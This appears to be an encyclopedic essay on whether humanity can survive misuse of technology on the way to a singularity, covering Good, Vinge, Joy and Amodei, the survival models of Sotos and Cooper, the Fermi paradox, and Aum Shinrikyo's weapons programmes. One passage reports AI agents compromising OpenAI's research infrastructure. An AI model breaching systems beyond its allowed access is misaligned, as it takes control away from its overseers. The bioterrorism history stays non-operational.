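# Can humanity reach a technological singularity without destroying itself through misuse of technology?

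## What is the question, and where does it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress is too fast or strange for people to foresee. Scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, and for much of that time they argued mainly about whether it could happen. People also began to worry that the technologies leading to such an intelligence, or invented by it, could give small groups or individuals the means to wreck civilization. If somebody used them that way, humanity might never reach the singularity, or might not survive it.

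### Definitions of the singularity

The idea in its modern form goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

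Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and built on it. He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent on their own, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, interfaces that link a person closely to a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His argument that progress would then accelerate suddenly rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions through the survival or death of animals, while humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able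 to run such tests even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

The term predates Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation from the 1950s or before in which John von Neumann said technology was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) later explained the choice of word. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

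The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider public, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his talk, Vinge lists that book among accounts of a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. In a "hard takeoff", the transition might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. The difference matters for misuse because during a soft takeoff people have years in which to decide how to use increasingly powerful tools. A hard takeoff leaves little time for that, and most of its danger comes from the new intelligence itself.

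The definition also combines claims that someone could accept or reject separately. Someone may accept that machines will surpass human intelligence but doubt that progress will then become abrupt, since experiments take time and institutions change slowly. Someone else may accept both claims but doubt that the outcome is unforeseeable. The worry about misuse depends only on technology continuing to increase the harm a person can do, so it would remain even if no abrupt change were coming.

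### How the worry about survival grew up

In his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a sequence of events that may have taken place on many worlds. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent species discovers laws of nature that let it save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations set limits on what may be done and pass safely through what Sagan called the "time of perils", while others perish.

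A second phrase, "technological adolescence", comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. Asked what single question she would put to an alien civilization, an astronomer hoping to represent humanity says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the image in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it.

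Both of Sagan's images depend on the assumption that the danger is temporary. Adolescents grow up, and a traveller who gets through a dangerous stretch of road leaves it behind. But the images are not evidence that a civilization with such powers ever becomes safer, and we can't check Sagan's story against other planets. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, complained that on questions of this kind humanity has essentially one experiment to observe, its own history.

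Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed about new technologies after a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies then in development: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines molecule by molecule. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, effectively unobtainable raw materials and closely guarded information, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Those obstacles limited such weapons mostly to states. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"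 and expected it to empower "extreme individuals".

Joy added that, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, so the damage it does need not depend on the size of the workshop that made it. A single person with few resources might then do harm that once required an army.

Two features of modern technology make misuse hard to prevent. The first is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools have both beneficial and harmful applications. In Joy's example, the genetic engineering that may cure most diseases could also let someone design a plague and release it on purpose. Nuclear technology split fairly well into civilian and military parts, and inspectors could measure radioactivity and detect tests. Joy saw no such division in the newer fields, which companies were developing for ordinary commercial reasons. AI is a more recent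 example. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as products of the same general progress in predicting text. A developer who wants the mathematical ability therefore also gets much of the hacking ability.

The other feature is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to many people. This happens as prices fall, researchers publish, rivals copy and thieves steal. As Joy observed, an idea doesn't have to be mined and refined, as the uranium for each new bomb does, and nobody can take it back once it has spread.

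Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product from atoms up, would come within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. His central claim is also stronger than his evidence for it. He reasoned from the nature of the technologies and had no record of attacks to draw on. Knowledge alone may not be enough to carry out an attack, since a written protocol may be useless to someone without laboratory practice. But Joy did establish that if materials and factories no longer stand in the way, safety depends instead on how hard the knowledge is to get and apply, and on who wants to apply it. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

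Vinge instead asked what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. In his 2007 talk, he called the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This means that it is the most probable of the futures in which no catastrophe comes first, but not necessarily that it is likely, since catastrophe might be more likely still. Vinge had also said in his 2005 talk that the singularity itself "could be catastrophic", and in his 1993 essay he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

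In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason from the same period, Vinge ranked the threats that might prevent a singularity. He put nuclear war between states first, and recalled the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days. If states did not destroy everyone, he said, terrorism would eventually become an existential threat. In the extreme case, technology would give "anyone having a bad hair day" the power to devastate continents.

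Vinge was describing a future without a singularity, though people who quote this line often leave that out. In that future, destructive power keeps growing but wisdom and intelligence do not. He was not predicting what superhuman intelligence would bring. But as one person becomes able to do more harm, everyone's safety comes to depend on the least stable person with access to the technology, and this can happen as easily on the way to a singularity as in a future without one. The danger is also a reason for haste that Joy did not accept. If people need greater intelligence to manage such a world, a civilization that stops short of it may stay exposed for good.

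### Misuse, accident and disobedient machines

Misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. Joy wrote of "accidents and abuses" together, because a dangerous organism does the same damage whether it escapes from a laboratory or someone releases it. Accidents and misuse still need different remedies, since better containment and training reduce accidents but do little to stop someone who intends harm.

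AI adds the danger that a system will act against its makers' wishes, which is neither misuse nor an accident in the ordinary sense. Amodei separates this danger from misuse with a thought experiment in which a "country of geniuses" appears in a data centre, with 50 million minds each more capable than any Nobel laureate. A national security adviser would ask whether the country had hostile aims of its own. Even if it followed instructions, like a nation of mercenaries, a terrorist might hire some of its people to cause destruction, and a dictator or a company that controlled the whole country might use it to seize power over the world. These last two cases are misuse, because the machines do what people tell them.

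For example, in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised the company's research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training. If an outsider had directed the agents to break in, the incident would have been misuse.

A machine docile enough to meet Good's condition of staying under control would also obey a murderer, unless its makers had taught it to refuse. Making AI obedient therefore does not prevent misuse, and may make AI more attractive to people who would abuse it. Vinge denied that obedience would last, writing in 1993 that a truly superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, misuse by people is mainly a danger before the singularity, while machines are powerful but still obey. If Good's docile machine is possible, the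 danger continues afterwards.

The answer also depends on how much destruction the question is about. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and many terrible events fall short of that. In his 2007 talk, Vinge plotted humanity's technology against its population over tens of thousands of years, and the Black Death was barely visible in the curve. He found it quite plausible that civilization would go through repeated disasters and recoveries, and admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, "except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth". His two remarks about individuals also describe different amounts of destruction. Devastating a continent would be worse than any war, but survivors elsewhere might rebuild. In the talk, he asked when technology would give "irritable individuals the power to kill us all",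 which would be much harder for an attacker to do.

Joy cited two early estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". As Joy reports them, neither estimate separates misuse from other causes, and Joy pointed out that both leave out the many horrid outcomes short of extinction. They reflect what two informed people believed around 2000 and are not enough to establish how dangerous misuse is.

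### Why feasibility has moved from the centre of the dispute

In 1993 Vinge had to argue at length that the singularity might happen at all. Roger Penrose and John Searle had published well-known objections to thinking machines. At a workshop in 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected the brain was up to ten billion times more powerful. By late 2026 AI companies were publishing measurements of how much of their own research AI carries out. AI's part in that research is an early, partial form of the loop Good described.

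In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In August its research organization used 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

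The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the share of tasks agents finished unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may come from researchers' choices about which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, credited people with every central idea.

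Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki's November post gave OpenAI's record of this loss. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The record shows the decline accelerating steeply in 2026.

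Part of the contrast comes from slow progress in the earlier years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the figure hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI itself credits most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. The record is therefore better evidence of faster AI progress than of AI improving itself. Stronger evidence of self-improvement comes from an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times,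 and judged that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain.

Other findings point to limits. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers said agents still lack taste in research and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before scaling it up. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, shows acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but none on the fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts had projected, and that the gap is widening.

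These results make the old objection that no machine could do such work much harder to maintain, though there is still plenty of dispute to be had about speed and about whether machines can supply the original ideas as well as the labour. The argument inside the industry has shifted accordingly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki warned in September of the dangers of accelerating progress, and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

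### The argument in premises

Joy's and Vinge's claims can be combined into an argument with four premises, though the two never set out a common case and they disagreed about what to do.

1. **Capability grows.** Technology keeps increasing the harm that one person or a small group can do. Competition makes the growth hard to stop, because, as Vinge put it in 1993, whoever forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.
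2. **It spreads.** A capability that begins with a few laboratories or governments reaches many people as costs fall and knowledge leaks or circulates freely.
3. **Some people would use it.** Among the many who come to hold such power, at least a few would choose mass destruction, even if the wish and the ability have seldom met in one person so far.
4. **Neither restriction nor defence is sure to hold.** Controls on access may fail against knowledge that anyone can copy, and protection may arrive too late or cover too little.

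If all four premises are true, a civilization that keeps acquiring such technology cannot count on surviving until the singularity, or for long after it. The premises do not make destruction certain, or even probable within any given century, because its likelihood depends on how many people hold the power, how often one of them tries to use it, and how often an attempt succeeds.

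## How long can a civilization last if many people are able to end it?

The physician John Sotos built a short model of how long a civilization can expect to survive. The model depends on E, the number of people, groups or governments able to end civilization, and P, the chance that each of them will do so in a given year.

### Sotos's model

Suppose each of E actors independently has probability P of ending civilization in a given year. The chance that civilization survives the year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). When P is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−EPy), where e is about 2.718. Setting that expression equal to one half gives the median survival time, about 0.7/(EP) years. Half of a large number of identical civilizations would be gone by then.

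EP is very nearly the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Very different worlds can have the same hazard rate. It would be 1.8% a year if nine nuclear-armed governments each had a 0.2% yearly chance of starting a war that ended civilization. It would also be 1.8% if 180,000 biologists each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of ending civilization.

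Sotos got the figure of 180,000 by counting the people who had published papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. There is no similar source for P, so one has to try a range of values. If P is one in ten million, the median survival time is about 39 years. If P is one in a billion, the hazard is 0.018% a year and the median is about 3,900 years. A world with 180,000 such actors would need P to be about one in 260 million to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

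A constant hazard rate is memoryless (*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, 2022), so these medians do not grow as a civilization gets older. At the higher value of P, a civilization that had already lasted 39 years would still have an even chance of lasting another 39.

The calculations so far hold E constant, but the number of people trained in genetic techniques has grown. If E grows by 2% a year, so does the hazard, and a median of y years under constant E becomes 50 ln(1 + y/50) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and 50 is one divided by the growth rate. The median of 39 years falls to 29, and the median of 3,900 years falls to 218.

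Growth in E shortens the longer figure far more, because it has more time to compound. By year 218, E would be about 14 million. Cutting P to a hundredth of its value makes the median a hundred times longer if E is constant, but if E is growing, each further cut of that size eventually adds only about 230 years. E cannot grow like this indefinitely, since after about 550 years it would exceed ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. But Sotos's own conclusion, that the median is decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about P, does not depend on growth lasting that long.

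### Why Cooper's simulation gave 8,000 years

The mathematician Joshua Cooper had estimated a much longer survival time in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). Cooper simulated a population of ten billion in which each person had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, and civilization lasted 8,000 years on average.

Cooper's civilization lasted far longer than Sotos's, even though Cooper assumed the same yearly chance of an attack per person as Sotos's pessimistic case and about 55,000 times as many people. At that rate, ten billion people would carry out a thousand attacks a year. If every attack ended civilization, the average lifetime would be about nine hours.

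The two results are consistent only if the yearly chance means different things in the two models. In Sotos's model, P is the chance that an actor ends civilization. In Cooper's, it has to be the chance that someone attacks, and nearly all attacks have to fail to end civilization. A thousand attacks a year for 8,000 years makes eight million attacks, so on average about one in eight million ends civilization. That is a yearly risk of one in 8,000, close to the roughly one in 5,600 that Sotos's model gives when P is one in a billion.

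The estimates of 39 years and 8,000 years therefore differ mostly because the two men made different assumptions about how often an attempt to kill everyone would fail. Neither had data on this, since nobody has succeeded.

### How well the assumptions hold

P should be the chance that someone attempts to end the world multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Basing P only on how often a trained biologist might want to end the world assumes a weapon that never fails. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, Sotos's 39 years would become about 39,000. There are good reasons to expect many failures: an organism may not spread, people may isolate themselves, and killing the last survivors on remote islands is harder than killing most of a city. Vinge's two remarks about individuals, one about devastating continents and the other about killing everybody, would need very different values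 of P.

The number of authors is a rough estimate of E. An author of a paper on genetic techniques may have done the statistics or recruited the patients, and may be unable to design a dangerous organism, let alone make and release one. But technicians, students and people in military or commercial laboratories may have the skills and never publish. The median would be a hundred times longer if only one author in a hundred has the ability, and ten times shorter if a new tool gave the ability to ten times as many people. The figure of 180,000 is best treated as a placeholder that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

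Actors are also not fully independent. Ten scientists who plot and strike together count as one actor. Attackers may also imitate one another, so that attempts come in bunches. For a given average number of attempts, bunching leaves more years with none, which raises the chance of survival. But future attackers can learn from a failed attack, which raises P for everyone who studies it. Governments frightened by the attack may instead lower P by guarding laboratories better.

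This means that P is unlikely to stay constant even if E does. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the hazard rate depend on the overall state of technology. That state may include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, which raises the hazard, as well as quick detection of new diseases and better vaccines, which lower it. Sotos's model holds P constant, which assumes without argument that such defenses never get ahead of the attackers. Its medians describe what would happen if present conditions stayed the same, so they are poor forecasts as conditions change.

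### Differences between people and doubts about the average

Some biologists are more likely than others to attempt mass murder. Most would never consider it, and a few might be many thousands of times more dangerous than the rest. Accounting for these differences hardly changes the result.

If one person carried the entire 1.8% annual hazard instead of 180,000 people sharing it, the chance of surviving a year would fall from 98.216% to 98.200%, and the median survival time would fall by about four months. Survival is slightly more likely when the risk is shared because two people may strike in the same year, and civilization can only end once. Concentrating the risk in one person removes that overlap. The distribution of risk matters much more for prevention, since police might find one very dangerous person but could not so easily watch 180,000 slightly dangerous ones.

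Uncertainty about a value of P that all the actors share, by contrast, greatly raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The right method is to calculate the chance of survival for each value and then average the results. The chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 66 million in the dangerous case and 84% in the safer case, so the average is 42%. Averaging the two values of P first and putting the result into the formula would wrongly give about 0.01%.

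The 42% is almost entirely the chance that we live in the safer case to begin with, not the result of the world becoming safer. Using a single average value means treating the dangerous case as if it applied a little to every possible future, when it would apply fully to half of them.

Biologists and statisticians have found the same effect elsewhere. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied how much a future reward is worth when something may prevent it from arriving. Its value falls exponentially with delay if the hazard is known and constant, but more slowly at long delays if the hazard is uncertain. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with average k, a natural choice, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), a formula that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* takes from Sozou's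 work. With k at 1.8% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 5%, compared with one in 66 million if the hazard were known to be 1.8% every year.

The estimated hazard also falls the longer civilization survives, even if the true hazard is constant. The demographic paper *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) compares this to a set of clocks, each ringing at its own constant rate. The "fast clocks ring early", so those still silent are slower on average. In the example with two values of P, the expected hazard starts at about 0.9% a year and drops below 0.3% after a century of survival, because the safer value has become much more likely.

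Humanity has little of that reassurance so far, because few people have had the relevant skills for more than a few decades, and if E is growing, the past was safer than the future will be. Wide uncertainty about P is easier to justify. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, asked six subject experts and five accomplished forecasters to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers, and all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

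### Does the silence of the sky support these models?

Cooper and Sotos both offered their models as solutions to the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of intelligent life if it is common. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 argument that a civilization whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could send them throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years. That is a tiny part of the age of the universe, so a single early civilization would have had enough time to do it.

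Cooper's answer was that every species that reaches space will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's answer, a population of civilizations shares one constant hazard, so half are left after one median lifetime, a quarter after two, and only one in 10^24 after eighty. With P at one in a billion and 180,000 actors, eighty median lifetimes take about 310,000 years, less than half the time Hart's probes would need. Sotos assumed that civilizations develop advanced biotechnology before they energetically colonize other stars.

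He compared this winnowing to the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever must be stopping nearly all lifeless planets from producing a civilization that spreads across space. According to the summary in *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the filter as a "probability barrier" and asked whether it lies behind us or ahead. If the barrier was the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity has already passed it. Finding traces of simple life on Mars would suggest that such life is common, which would make it more likely that the barrier is ahead. Cooper and Sotos both put it ahead.

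*Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) runs the argument in reverse, using the lack of detected civilizations to limit how long they typically last. It uses a version of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the number of suitable planets, the chance that each produces a technological species, and the fraction of a planet's habitable life that such a species lasts. The calculation takes a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about five billion years, and optimistically assumes that every one produces a technological civilization. The number of civilizations existing at any moment is then their typical lifespan in years divided by 5,000. If we are alone, that number is at most about one, so the typical lifespan is at most about 5,000 years.

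Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction of how long civilizations last. The bound also depends heavily on the optimistic assumption. If only one suitable planet in a hundred produces a technological species, it rises to 500,000 years. They add that civilizations lasting between 5,000 and about 100,000 years might exist at the same time without noticing one another, because messages and ships take so long to cross the galaxy. Their 5,000 years is close to Cooper's 8,000 and to the 5,600-year average that Sotos's model gives when P is one in a billion, but these figures don't confirm one another, since each follows from its own chosen inputs.

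The silence may not need a special explanation. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the puzzle comes from putting single best guesses into the Drake equation, when the guesses for some terms, such as the chance that life begins, could be wrong by enormous factors. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains that a large average number of civilizations is compatible with a good chance that there are none, just as a coin toss that pays either a fortune or nothing has a large average payout but often pays nothing. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew many random combinations from the range of published estimates and counted how often the galaxy came out empty. Putting an average P into Sotos's formula is a similar mistake, because the average hides the possibilities that matter most.

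A more specific weakness of Sotos's model as a filter is that it allows almost no exceptions. If one civilization in a thousand learns to reduce its hazard to zero, the surviving fraction after eighty median lifetimes is one in a thousand instead of one in 10^24, and some of those survivors ought to be visible if civilizations are common. The one-in-10^24 figure depends on every civilization having the same hazard and none ever reducing it. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) assumes instead that the longer detectable signals of technology have lasted, the longer they can be expected to continue. Their lifetimes then follow a power law, with many more very long-lived cases than Sotos's exponential decline would leave.

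Even if a filter lies ahead, we can't infer from the silence that it is deliberate misuse. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) suggests AI as the filter, and nuclear war or exhausted resources would also fit. Traces of destroyed civilizations would be better evidence, and *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) proposes looking for them. Until somebody finds such traces, we can learn little from astronomy about the value of EP on Earth.

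### What lasting survival requires

The models become more useful when E and P can change over time. Each year's hazard is then the product of that year's E and P, and the sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of surviving the period is e^(−H), which is about 50% when H is 0.7 and about 5% when H is 3.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a civilization has some chance of lasting forever only if its cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. If the hazard stays above some fixed level above zero, however low, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. The hazard therefore has to approach zero fast enough to keep the total finite. The table compares four paths that start from a hazard of 1.8% a year, where t is the number of years from now.

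| Path of the yearly hazard | Cumulative hazard over all time | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.8% | Infinite | 1 in 66 million | 0 |
| 1.8% divided by (1 + t/50) | Infinite | 6.5% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 1.3 | 27% | 27% |
| 1.8% divided by (1 + t/50)² | 0.9 | 42% | 41% |

In the second row, catastrophe is still certain because the hazard falls towards zero too slowly. When the hazard is uncertain, the survival probability 1/(1 + kt) also approaches zero over time. Uncertainty therefore lengthens expected survival, but it makes permanent survival possible only if it includes some chance that the cumulative hazard is finite. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the cumulative hazard is finite and small should give humanity nearly a 10% chance of surviving permanently, even if catastrophe is certain in the other 90% of cases.

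If E keeps growing by 2% a year, P has to fall by about 2% a year to keep the hazard constant. For a civilization with a starting hazard of 1.8% to have an even chance of lasting indefinitely, P would have to keep falling by about 4.6% a year, halving every fifteen years. With a starting hazard of 0.018%, P would have to fall only slightly faster than 2% a year. A low P today therefore makes the task much easier, but P still has to keep falling.

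Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with the same structure. One factor in their hazard rises as (1 + t)^k, while safety improves on a fixed schedule that divides the hazard by (1 + t)². Survival is possible if k is less than 1, because the cumulative hazard is then finite, but impossible if k is more than 1, because the cumulative hazard is infinite. In Sotos's terms, the rising factor could be E and the falling one P, and survival depends on whether P falls fast enough to offset the rise in E. A May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury raised the possibility that modern economies are systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at producing the safeguards to control them. If that is true and remains so, the cumulative hazard will increase without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that faster growth usually lowers the cumulative hazard, partly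 because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology.

"For good" has a practical limit because civilization also faces natural hazards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. To reduce the hazard from misuse to that upper limit with 180,000 capable actors, P would have to be about one in 160 billion, which is about 160 times lower than Sotos's more optimistic value.

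Surviving a short dangerous period is much easier than surviving indefinitely, because only the risk during that period counts. Suppose superhuman intelligence arrives in twenty years. If the risk of self-destruction is 1.8% a year, humanity has about a 70% chance of living to see it. If the risk is 0.018% a year, the chance is 99.6%. Both figures assume the risk never falls, so a civilization that was certain to destroy itself eventually could still be very likely to reach the singularity first.

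Sagan's "time of perils" ends only if the yearly risk afterwards falls so low that the rest of the future adds little to the total risk. Superhuman intelligence might bring this about, for example by making new diseases easy to detect and cure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted such a drop without defending it strongly. If the risk settled at one in 100,000 a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the next thousand years but only a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred thousand.

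## Who would use such power, and how often?

P, each actor's yearly chance of ending civilization, depends on both motive and ability. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that people have rarely had both and that AI may soon make the combination more common.

### Motive, ability and the gap between them

Amodei starts from Joy's warning about extreme individuals. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, so the danger from individuals stays fairly small as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

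He adds that people with the ability to cause mass harm may be less likely than others to have a motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. Such a person has a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers.

A sufficiently capable AI model would remove this protection. Over weeks or months, it could guide an ordinary person through a long technical process and help correct mistakes. The loner would then have the expert's ability without the expert's career or temperament. Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as this becomes possible. But he sees a serious risk that, across millions of people and a few years, someone will carry out a major attack, potentially killing millions.

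Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei. He replies that if an attack is hard, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if skilled people rarely turn to violence. Suppose a million experts include one would-be mass murderer, while a hundred million other people include ten thousand. The others are a hundred times as likely to have the motive, but if only experts can succeed, every successful attacker will be an expert. The reply is sound, but it means we can't tell from a list of successful attackers whether skilled people are less likely to have the motive.

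Violence that needs little skill is better evidence of who would use such power. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) describes how the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 built 99 improvised explosive devices and turned propane tanks into bombs. They killed 13 people, but all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if the propane bombs had worked. The killers wanted a far larger massacre than they had the skill to carry out, and Amodei fears that AI will close this kind of gap.

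### Three attackers and what limited them

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had an extreme motive and considerable means. It began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) traces the last change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won only a token number of votes. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), the cult wanted to kill everyone except several thousand of its members.

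By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its head of biological work, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology as a doctoral student. Amodei mistakenly calls him the cult's leader. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult sprayed large quantities of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

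*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on later interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who uses that study, thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He expects that even with one, its crude production and spraying would have caused few casualties. Endo also lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

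Aum had more success with chemistry than with biology. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's sarin, a nerve agent, killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it killed 13 on the Tokyo subway and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016).

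The police might have stopped the cult earlier. Arrests over a land purchase in 1990 frightened its leaders into dismantling their weapons facilities, and they did not revive the biological work until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from a cult building. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure with biological weapons, despite its wealth and determination, as evidence of how difficult mass-casualty bioterrorism is. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty, and warns that a later group may be less inept. An AI adviser could correct planning errors more easily than it could replace years of laboratory practice, so Aum's failure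 is less reassuring if bungling mattered more than the inherent difficulty.

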